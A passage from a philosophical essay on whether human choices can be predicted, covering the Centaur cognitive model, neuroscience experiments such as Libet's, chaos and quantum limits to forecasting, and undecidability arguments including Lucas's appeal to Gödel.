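A recent computer model shows how far prediction can go without measuring neural states. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on text records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. Centaur takes the experiment's instructions and a record of what a participant has seen and done so far, and gives probabilities for the participant's next choice.

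They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made was about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialised models from cognitive science and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them on a magic-carpet version of a task about spaceships, a version missing from its training data.

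Centaur makes these predictions without measuring anyone's brain. It uses an external state, the history of a session, in place of the participant's internal state. Its own activations did help predict brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, and helped more after the model was trained on human choices. But this correlation could arise because the model and the people were dealing with the same task.

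Some critics suspected that Centaur succeeds by a shortcut. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order always to answer J. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the participants' past choices, it did so on two. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, although it did worse in all these conditions than with the full text.

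Even without the instructions, the text still described what participants saw and what they won or lost. To separate this information about the task from past choices, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then hid the content of the stimuli and feedback while keeping the layout of the text and the past choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and reduced their performance to below chance. Past choices alone therefore cannot account for how well these models perform, and the same is probably true of Centaur, since it was trained on the same data.

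A model can also predict people's choices one at a time but behave quite unlike people when it runs alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) explains this with a game in which one of two options is rewarded more often, until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right most of the time. When it plays alone, it tends to keep choosing the same option after the reversal. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all.

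Binz and colleagues had reported better results when Centaur responded to its own earlier choices. In a task where players choose between exploring and collecting rewards, it scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the characteristic human pattern in the same task, but they used a different measure, which may explain part of the disagreement.

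Centaur's memory differs from ours more plainly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argued that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. Most people start to fail at remembering lists of around seven digits. In one of the paper's tests, described in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur remembered lists of up to 64 items perfectly.

Better training might remove these faults, but it would not by itself supply an explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of cognition, and that the same method could model almost any data with some statistical regularity. For example, a serious theory of memory rules out memories becoming easier to recall over time, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict that pattern if the data contained it. Binz and colleagues did find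 that Centaur predicted people in a set of economic games with 64% accuracy, compared with 35% for an artificial player. But Centaur had learned from human data, so this result does not show what it would have learned from other data.

Different systems can also make similar predictions. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about a decision task without training them on human choices, and reported that some fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Their comparison used only 300 human decisions, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The general point does not depend on this result. If systems with different internal mechanisms predict the same choices, we cannot tell from the predictions which of them works as people do.

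Prediction can still help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each with ratings from four experts. Another language model suggested a rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and break ties by following the best expert. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did, which showed that the rule was missing something. In the cases where the rule failed and Centaur succeeded, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but one from a better expert. They then replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the best expert, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Unlike Centaur, the new rule describes what people might be doing, although not how their brains do it.

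### A chip with nothing hidden

Centaur's critics can say that the model never had access to the relevant internal states. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the opposite case, a system in which every internal state can be inspected. The system was a simple 1970s processor used in an Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The chip is deterministic, and the simulation is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

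Anyone who runs the simulation can therefore work out what the chip will do next. Electrical engineering students learn that a processor works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead a researcher from the data to that description.

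They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. These 385 belong to circuits that do simple general jobs, such as adding binary digits, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong has a function specific to that game.

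Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although the five that Jonas and Kording singled out had no direct part in setting it. A statistical method for finding which signals influence others identified some connections correctly but missed others. An analysis of all the transistors together correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but explained little about how the chip processes information.

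The experiment has limits as a model of brain research. The simulation covered only how three games start up, and Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also warned against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Their results concern the particular methods they used, and other methods might do better on the same data.

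The simulation meets part of Machamer, Darden and Craver's demand. It includes the parts, what each part does and how they are connected, so one can trace any output back through the transistors that produced it. The analyses failed to recover how those transistors are organised into registers, adders and instructions, and without knowing this, someone could follow every voltage correctly and not realise that the chip was adding two numbers.

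The chip is a mechanism even though these methods failed to explain it, so a similar failure with a brain would be no evidence that people are not mechanisms. The case for human mechanism has to come from evidence that neural states and inputs determine what people do, and that general laws connect those states and inputs to behaviour.

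## How far brain states predict behaviour

Most attempts to predict human behaviour from brain activity have used simple choices, such as when to press a button or which of two buttons to press. Participants have no reason to prefer one option, so whatever determines their choice is probably inside them. Researchers have not all predicted the same thing, and one who can tell that a person is about to move may still not know which hand the person will use.

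### The readiness potential

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow negative voltage builds up at the scalp for a second or more before people move voluntarily. Researchers usually study this readiness potential by averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement.

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared when the build-up of electrical activity in the brain began with when people felt the urge to move. They studied six students, and one student's recordings were mostly unusable. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. When the students described all 40 movements in a series as spontaneous,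 the averaged activity began to build up about 350 milliseconds before the average reported urge. When they had planned some of the movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the act. The students had only one movement to make, so there was no choice between actions to predict. The averages included only recordings that ended in a movement, so they cannot show how often a similar build-up of brain activity occurred without one, which a forecaster would need to know. *The performance of mind* also points out that the students had already consciously decided to make the movement, and only its exact timing was undecided.

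### Left or right

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had people choose between two buttons in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through slow changes in blood oxygen. Participants watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The team tested 36 people beforehand, scanned 14 who used the two buttons about equally often, and analysed the data from 12.

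A pattern-recognition program, trained on some of each person's data and tested on the rest, found that activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the coming choice seven seconds before participants reported deciding. Since blood flow lags behind nerve cell activity, Soon and colleagues put the true lead at up to ten seconds. They could also partly predict the timing of the decision, up to five seconds ahead, from other regions involved in preparing movements.

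The accuracy was low. *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013), a later report from the same group, gave it as up to about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and reached 57% (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, 2011). Identifying one of two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and a forecast that is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03 bits. Allefeld and colleagues also explained that the program classified patterns that each summarised a whole run of the experiment, so the 60% was not a success rate for individual presses.

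A person's previous button press predicts the next one about as well as a brain scan does. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, gave 20 students the same task and tried to predict each press from the one before it. Their predictions were right 61.6% of the time for the 12 students who met the original study's standard of balance. For 19 of the 20 students, the rate was 55.4%, which could easily have been luck. Allefeld and colleagues then analysed the original participants' presses and found that the previous press predicted the next one 64% of the time. People trying to be spontaneous switch more often than chance, and these participants changed buttons on about 65% of trials.

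The scans may therefore have contained traces of the previous press, which the program used to predict the next one. Soon and colleagues had argued against this. The presses came 21.6 seconds into a trial on average, and the predictive information grew with time since the previous press, whereas a leftover trace should fade. Lages and Jaworska accepted that their results were not enough to dismiss the original finding, but noted that short gaps between presses were common and could have allowed some traces to remain. In 2014 the original group published a further analysis, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*.

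The early signal therefore probably reflects more than the last button press. It might be a slight bias towards one hand that a later process usually confirms but often overrides. But these results do not show how much a scan would improve a forecast that already used past presses, which are external events that anyone in the room could have recorded.

### Recordings from single nerve cells

An fMRI signal combines the activity of huge numbers of cells over several seconds. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports much finer data from twelve people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients did Libet's clock task while the electrodes recorded from 1,019 units, each a single cell or a small cluster. In the medial frontal lobe,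 128 of 760 units changed their firing rate in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge to move.

The team trained a program to distinguish activity at a given moment before the urge from baseline activity, recorded between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the urge. Using 256 units from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the program was right more than 80% of the time at 700 milliseconds before the urge, compared with 50% for guessing.

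The team pooled those 256 units from different patients and treated them as one population. In one session with 37 units recorded together in one patient, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the program only had to tell two known periods apart. Someone forecasting from live recordings would have to judge every moment, with many more chances for false alarms. A second analysis came closer to this by searching each trial for the moment of the urge. It missed the urge altogether in 2% of trials, and its estimates were 152 milliseconds early on average, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds.

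These figures are higher than the 60% from fMRI, but most of the patients could press only with the right index finger, so the program was predicting that they would move, or when, rather than which hand they would use. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* makes the same distinction about Libet's result, noting that, for all we know, the readiness potential helps to cause a decision without favouring any of the options. Fried and colleagues did let three patients choose a hand, and could predict the choice well above chance from 83 units, which is promising but comes from a very small sample.

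### A build-up without an early decision

Researchers agree that activity builds up before spontaneous movements, at least on average, but they dispute what the build-up is. It could result from how the recordings are selected and averaged. Suppose a share price wanders at random and an investor sells whenever it reaches 100. The average price over the days before each sale will climb smoothly towards 100, even though nothing was pushing the price up, because we selected only periods that ended at 100.

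Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the readiness potential arises in much the same way. In their model, a level of activity x changes in each short interval Δt by

(I − kx)Δt + random noise

Here I is a weak constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls x back down. The push alone would leave x below the threshold for movement, but noise carries it over at a moment that isn't fixed in advance. The team chose the model's parameters to fit how long people waited before moving, then used the same parameters to predict the shape of the average readiness potential of 14 people. The prediction matched the measured shape very closely (r² = 0.96).

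They also tested a new prediction, using trials in which participants had to press as soon as they heard a click. If activity constantly drifts up and down, the fastest responses should come when it already happens to be near the threshold, so a negative voltage should precede them even though participants could not have known that a click was coming. They found that the voltage was more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third. This is good evidence that at least part of the build-up is not preparation for a movement that the brain has already chosen.

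The model also explains why early forecasts would be poor. If two runs start from different levels but receive the same noise, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), so knowing the present level helps only for a time of about 1/k. After that, the outcome depends mostly on noise that had not yet occurred when the forecast was made. Measuring whatever produces the noise might improve the forecast, but the model does not show whether that is possible.

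The cause of the build-up before movement is still disputed. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) describes three candidate accounts. In the traditional account, the build-up starts with a definite event, such as the beginning of preparation. The second is the noise account, and in the third, activity climbs steadily at a rate that varies from trial to trial. The third account can also reproduce the shape of the potential and the waiting times, so a good fit to these is not specific evidence for the noise account. A further complication is that about a third of individual trials show a positive shift before the movement instead of a negative one, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*.

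In one earlier study, researchers interrupted people at random and found the readiness potential only when people reported that they were already preparing to move. In another, a program timed the interruptions by whether it detected the potential, and people reported preparing more often when it was present. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some people in the random-interruption study had been interrupted too late to stop themselves from moving. They told 24 students to hold still if they heard a tone and then to say whether they had been preparing to move. Among the 20 students with a visible readiness potential, the build-up appeared before the tone only in trials where they failed to stop. When the team combined those trials with the ones where students reported preparing, they reproduced the result of the random-interruption study. This is a convincing explanation of that result,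 but one of the three researchers devised the noise account, and a replication by critics of that account would be stronger evidence.

### Animals with mapped nervous systems

Researchers can see far more of an animal's brain than of a person's. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used activity from across the whole cortex to predict spontaneous movements in mice several seconds ahead. In smaller animals, researchers have also mapped the connections between nerve cells, producing a map called a connectome.

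The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells. John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986, but the wiring diagram has not been enough to predict the worm's behaviour. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues switched on cells one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, for more than 23,000 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted. One reason is that worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not directly connected to, and wiring diagrams do not show these routes.

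Fruit flies have given better results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the fly's whole central brain, with over 125,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple firing rule. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used the likely transmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that respond to sugar and that the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts when activated, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model therefore predicts behaviour from structure, but the behaviour is short and reflex-like. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so it cannot represent a fly that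 is hungry, tired or already doing something else.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. The connectome gave them the wiring but not how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong each type of synapse is. They filled in these unknowns by training the network to detect motion in videos, which they assumed to be the circuit's purpose. The trained models agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the team had trained them without any recordings of neural activity. This method would be harder to use on a circuit whose purpose is less obvious.

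Even a complete connectome may not determine neural activity. For example, if two cells excite each other with connection strength w, and each multiplies its total input by a gain g, a pulse that starts in one cell returns to it multiplied by (gw)². With w = 1, the pulse dies away if g is 0.9 and grows if g is 1.1, although the wiring diagram is the same in both cases. In state-table terms, the connectome gives part of the transition rule but none of the current state.

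Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in large simulated networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built pairs of networks with identical connections but different cell properties, then trained one to imitate the other. The shared wiring often did little to make their activity alike, but recordings from a small subset of the cells removed most of the ambiguity. A wiring map combined with some recordings may therefore be far more useful than either alone.

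In mice, the best predictions have come from recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network on the activity of visual cortex in mice watching natural videos. With a little extra data, they could fit the network to a new mouse and predict how that mouse's cells would respond to kinds of image absent from the training, such as moving dots. The model also uses measurements of the mouse's running and pupils, but it predicts only how visual cells respond, not what the mouse will do about what it sees.

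### How fast errors grow

Better instruments and larger maps will improve all these predictions, but in some systems only slightly, because tiny errors in the measured state grow exponentially.

Let δ be the error in the initial measurement and suppose that errors grow at a rate proportional to their size, with constant λ. After time t the error is

d(t) = δe^(λt)

The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches the largest value we can tolerate, Δ. Setting d(T) = Δ and solving for T gives

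T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Forecast time grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold gain in precision adds only a fixed amount of time. If λ is 1 per second and the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerated one, the forecast lasts about 6.9 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more precise adds ln(10⁶), or about 13.8 seconds. To predict a full minute ahead, the initial error would have to be about 10²⁶ times smaller than the tolerated one.

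Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. An error of that size, 10⁻¹¹ metres, grows to a metre in about 37 doublings, so it only has to double about every ten days to reach a metre within a year.

The formula is an approximation that uses an average growth rate and applies only while errors are small. If λ is negative, errors shrink and there is no horizon of this kind. The horizon applies to the detailed state, and coarser facts may stay predictable for much longer, as the climate does compared with the weather. Laplace's intelligence has an infinite horizon because its δ is zero. Any predictor that has to measure with instruments has a finite horizon, even if determinism is true.

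### Chaos and noise in brains

A system is chaotic if λ is positive and its states stay within bounds. Whether brains are chaotic in this sense is not settled. Theory makes it plausible. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988) that large networks with random connections become chaotic once the connections are strong enough, although the connections in real brains are not random.

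The most direct evidence comes from London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*. They made a single cell in a rat's cortex fire one extra pulse and estimated that this caused about 28 extra pulses among the cells it connects to. If each of those pulses had a similar effect, the disturbance would spread very quickly. They concluded that the exact timing of most pulses must be largely noise, and that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates, which are less sensitive to such disturbances.

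Single neurons can respond very consistently to the same input. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same current into cells in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the pulses drifted apart across repetitions, but when it fluctuated, more like the input a cell receives in a living brain, the pulses came at the same times to within a millisecond. Much of the variation in a cell's firing in a living brain may therefore come from its inputs. Synapses also add variation, because a pulse that arrives at a synapse often releases no transmitter.

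Some variation that looks like noise comes from a state that hasn't been measured. *Where's the Noise* describes a model network that has no random element, but whose activity varies much as a brain's does. A simple program could use the network's activity just before a stimulus to predict both how its cells would respond and which decision the network would reach. An experimenter who ignored that earlier activity would attribute the variation to chance. Variability therefore doesn't prove randomness, although synapses in real brains may still be random.

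Nobody has measured λ for a whole human brain, so the figure of 1 per second is only an illustration. A single value also wouldn't be enough to show how predictable behaviour is, because behaviour can be stable even when the underlying brain activity is unstable. A person walking to the door will almost certainly reach it even if a few thousand pulses change. Small disturbances should matter most when the options are evenly balanced, as they are in the button experiments. The modest accuracy of predictions in those experiments may therefore underestimate how predictable people are when they have a strong reason to do one thing.

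### Quantum chance

Chaos limits predictors who cannot measure perfectly. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, some events have only probabilities until they happen, which limits even Laplace's intelligence. If such an event shifts a molecule at a synapse and the shift grows as the formula describes, it could change which button someone presses. New disturbances of size ε keep occurring, so the prediction horizon stays near (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε) however small δ becomes.

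The idea that the brain can amplify a chance quantum event is much weaker than the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, which Max Tegmark argued against in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He calculated that the quantum states such a computer needs would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, far too short to affect nerve pulses, which take about a thousandth of a second. His calculation leaves amplification possible because it does not require those states to last.

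If quantum randomness in the brain were amplified enough to affect behaviour, determinism about behaviour would be false, but most of the mechanistic account could still be true. The argument for mechanism still holds if neural states fix only the probabilities of what a person does next. If physics supplies those probabilities, a person is a machine with a random element, and even the best possible predictor could give only the probability of each action.

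In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that chance with known odds is no more like freedom than clockwork is. He asked whether some human choices might lack even known odds, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. His proposal starts from the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum processes preserve the overlap between two states, a number s that is 0 if the states are perfectly distinguishable and 1 if they are the same. A machine that copied both states would turn one copy of each into two, changing the overlap from s to s². Since the overlap must stay the same, s = s², which is true only if s is 0 or 1, so no machine can copy two states that partly overlap.

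Aaronson then supposed that some quantum states have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, perhaps in ancient radiation. The laws of physics govern how such states develop, but do not determine what they were at the start. If one of them reached a brain and chaos amplified it into a choice, a predictor could not have inferred the state from earlier records, because there would be none, or copied it without disturbing it. No predictor inside the universe could then foresee the choice or even calculate its probability. Aaronson presented this as a speculation that science could undermine, for instance if someone built a machine that predicted people's behaviour well from brain scans.

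One objection is that there is no evidence that any choice depends on such a state. Brains are warm and full of ordinary molecular noise, so a stray particle of ancient radiation would be one small disturbance among an enormous number. The ban on copying may also be irrelevant. If behaviour depends on the strength of synapses and the concentration of chemicals, a sufficiently good scan could record these without copying any quantum state, just as one can copy a book without copying its atoms. A physicist could also still assign sensible odds to the radiation, since its overall statistics are well known. Aaronson would reply that good statistics for the whole do not establish the odds for a particular state, but this might not matter to someone whose predictions are right 99% of the time.

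The proposal would also do little by itself to make us free. If a particle from the early universe tips my decision, it is hard to see why the decision is more mine than if a nearby synapse had tipped it. Aaronson did not claim otherwise. He asked whether a kind of unpredictability that might be necessary for free will is physically possible. It appears to be, but nothing yet suggests that it exists.

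### Matching the statistics

Even if chaos, quantum chance or both make it permanently impossible to predict a brain exactly, a digital machine might still match the brain's statistics. In Turing's example, a digital computer matches the statistics of an analogue calculator whose values for π vary slightly.

Turing suggested that a digital computer could imitate an analogue calculator's answers for π by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. If the calculator follows the same odds, no test on the printed values, however long, could tell the two machines apart. Yet when both print a value at the same moment, they will agree only about 37% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). Guessing 3.14 every time would predict the calculator better, with 55% of guesses correct, but would imitate it very badly because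 the calculator's answers vary.

Turing also explained why digital machines avoid the avalanche problem. A switch that is slightly out of position still counts as on, so small physical errors disappear at each step instead of growing. An error large enough to flip a switch can still change everything that follows. A digital simulation of a brain could therefore make the same choices every time it ran from the same state, yet diverge within seconds from the brain it was copied from.

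## What undecidability and incompleteness imply

Even someone who knows a digital machine's transition rule and current state exactly can face questions about its behaviour that no general method can answer. Some people have concluded from this that human decisions must be unpredictable, and others that people are not machines.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and stop, while others run for ever. The halting problem asks for one method that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program will stop on that input. Turing proved in the 1930s that no computer program can do this. The proof has three steps:

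1. Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the problem.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program p, it runs H to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input. If H's result is "stops", D loops for ever. If the result is "loops", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H's result is "stops", D loops, and if the result is "loops", D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

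Logicians call this a diagonal proof. It can be pictured as a table with every program down the side and the text of every program along the top, where each entry records whether that program stops on that text. D differs from each program at the diagonal entry, which records whether the program stops on its own text. D therefore can't be in the table, although the table lists every program.

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much wider result. If a property concerns what a program computes, not how its text is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property.

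One such property is outputting "red" for at least one input. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, silently runs p on x, and then outputs "red". The new program outputs "red" if p stops on x and nothing otherwise. A method that could always tell whether a program ever outputs "red" would therefore solve the halting problem. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

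Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but neither implies that any particular program is unpredictable. A method can still give correct answers for many programs if it may return "don't know" for the rest. The theorems also don't affect questions about a fixed number of steps, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

The theorems also assume machines with unlimited storage. If a machine has s internal states and receives no new input, within s steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself for ever. Running it for s steps therefore settles whether it will ever stop. This is easy for the two-lamp box but would take far too long for a machine with as many possible states as Turing's small programme at Manchester. For real computers, and presumably for brains, the obstacle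 is the time needed rather than the halting problem.

### Lloyd's argument about decisions

In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd (2013) applied this reasoning to decisions. He treated a decider as any system that answers a problem with yes or no, by a process a computer could simulate. If there is no limit on how long deciders may take, the undecidability of the halting problem implies that no general method can predict all their decisions, or even whether they will reach one.

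Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considered a version in which silence counts as "no" after a certain number of steps. A general method can now predict every decision, by running each decider until its deadline. But it cannot always finish within that deadline. To see why, number the deciders and the problems, and make a table of every decider's answer to every problem. Suppose a predictor could work out any entry within the time limit. Someone could then use it to build a new decider, whose answer to problem k is always the opposite of decider k's answer. The new decider would also meet the deadline, so it would have its own number in the table, and its answer to the problem with that number would have to be the opposite of itself. Any general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider. (It need not take vastly longer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns,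 who devised this kind of proof, showed that roughly the square of the time limit is enough for the new decider's answers.)

The theorem Lloyd relies on shows that every general predictor is too slow for some decider and some problem, but it does not show that any human choice is among these hard cases. Lloyd drew a stronger conclusion, that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it, and used this to explain why people feel free.

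Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. Lloyd took this to show that our choices can be hidden from us but not from others. The theorem cannot explain why his wife could predict his order when he could not, since it applies equally to predictors inside and outside the decider.

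The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a computation rather than the time they take, and Lloyd accepted that a fast enough simulation of a brain could reach a decision before the brain did.

### Computational irreducibility

Lloyd's theorem is about methods that must work for every decider. The physicist Stephen Wolfram claimed that some individual systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their state after n steps is to work through the steps. Other systems have shortcuts. To find out which lamp the two-lamp box will light on the millionth press, for example, one needs to know only the last two presses.

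One of Wolfram's examples is a row of black and white cells that produces a new row at each step. A cell in the new row is black if exactly one of two conditions held in the old row: its left neighbour was black, or the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) was black. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find the middle cell's colour in row 1,000 is to work out the 999 rows before it.

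Irreducibility is hard to define exactly. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that the simple definition fails if a calculation can reach step n through steps that differ slightly from the system's own. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a stricter definition, which requires every efficient program for finding step n to compute, in essence, all the earlier steps too. They proved that computing such a system's nth state cannot be faster than simulating it. It is unclear how many systems meet this definition, and failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

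In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram wrote that he strongly suspected processes of this kind in the brain are the main source of our apparent freedom, with no need for chaos or quantum chance. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free.

As with chaos, a process can be irreducible in detail and still be easy to predict in outline. For example, Lloyd's wife knew what he would have for lunch without having to simulate his brain.

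### Simulations that finish late

If a system is irreducible, a simulation of it needs about as many steps as the system itself. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that the simulation can still finish first, because a faster computer takes less time over each step. Simulating a brain this quickly would be very demanding, since the computer would have to keep up with billions of cells working at once.

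Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Free agency and determinism*, argued that whether a person has free will cannot depend on whether a simulation predicts their choice before or after they make it. They imagined a cook called John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts and chooses according to his mood and memories. His world is deterministic down to the smallest detail. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment, put the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the simulation run. If it finishes early, they can tell John at breakfast that they already knew he would make an omelette in memory of his late wife. If it finishes late, they open the safe afterwards and show him the same result.

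The late result comes too late to serve as a forecast, but it is as good as the early one as evidence for mechanism, because the computer had only the previous evening's data and nobody could adjust its result after seeing the breakfast. If the result matched John's choice, it would support the claim that his choice can be derived from his state and the rules. Irreducibility is therefore compatible with predictability in principle, at least for an outside predictor with a fast enough computer.

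Krumm and Müller also conjectured that a computer able to reproduce the outputs of every other machine must, in most cases, do so by simulating the machine step by step. If this is true of predicting John, the simulation will include some counterpart of his memory of his wife, so the prediction will not bypass his reasons. Krumm and Müller could not prove the conjecture and found it hard even to state precisely.

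### A claim about prediction horizons

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combined limits from logic with limits from chaos. An agent that predicts a chaotic environment with limited precision has a finite prediction horizon. Ganguly argued that no agent can calculate its own horizon for every such environment. Ganguly reasoned that doing so would amount to solving the halting problem, and also cited the logician Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

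The proof is only a sketch, and it has gaps. To rely on the halting problem, Ganguly needs a way to turn any program into an environment whose horizon shows whether the program stops, and the paper does not give one. The halting problem is hard because a search for the stopping point may never end. In Ganguly's setting, the error must exceed the tolerated level by a time given by the paper's formula, so an agent that knew the environment's rule would have only finitely many time steps to check. It might still be impossible to check infinitely many starting states at each step, but the paper does not show this.

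A system that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to prove how fast errors grow in a particular calculation, so the appeal to Gödel does not supply the missing step. Ganguly also suggested that language models' mistakes in long chains of reasoning may come from limits of this kind, but called this suggestion illustrative, not empirical.

A more modest conclusion follows directly from Rice's theorem: no program can examine every possible predictor and always determine whether its forecasts are correct.

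### Lucas's argument against mechanism

None of these results implies that people are not machines, though the Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought Gödel's theorems did. The theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

In 1931 Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about numbers could also describe what a system can prove. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true.

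Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a fixed, finite set of starting assumptions and types of operation. Someone could write these down as a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G.
3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
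4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other consistent machine, so the mathematician is not a machine.

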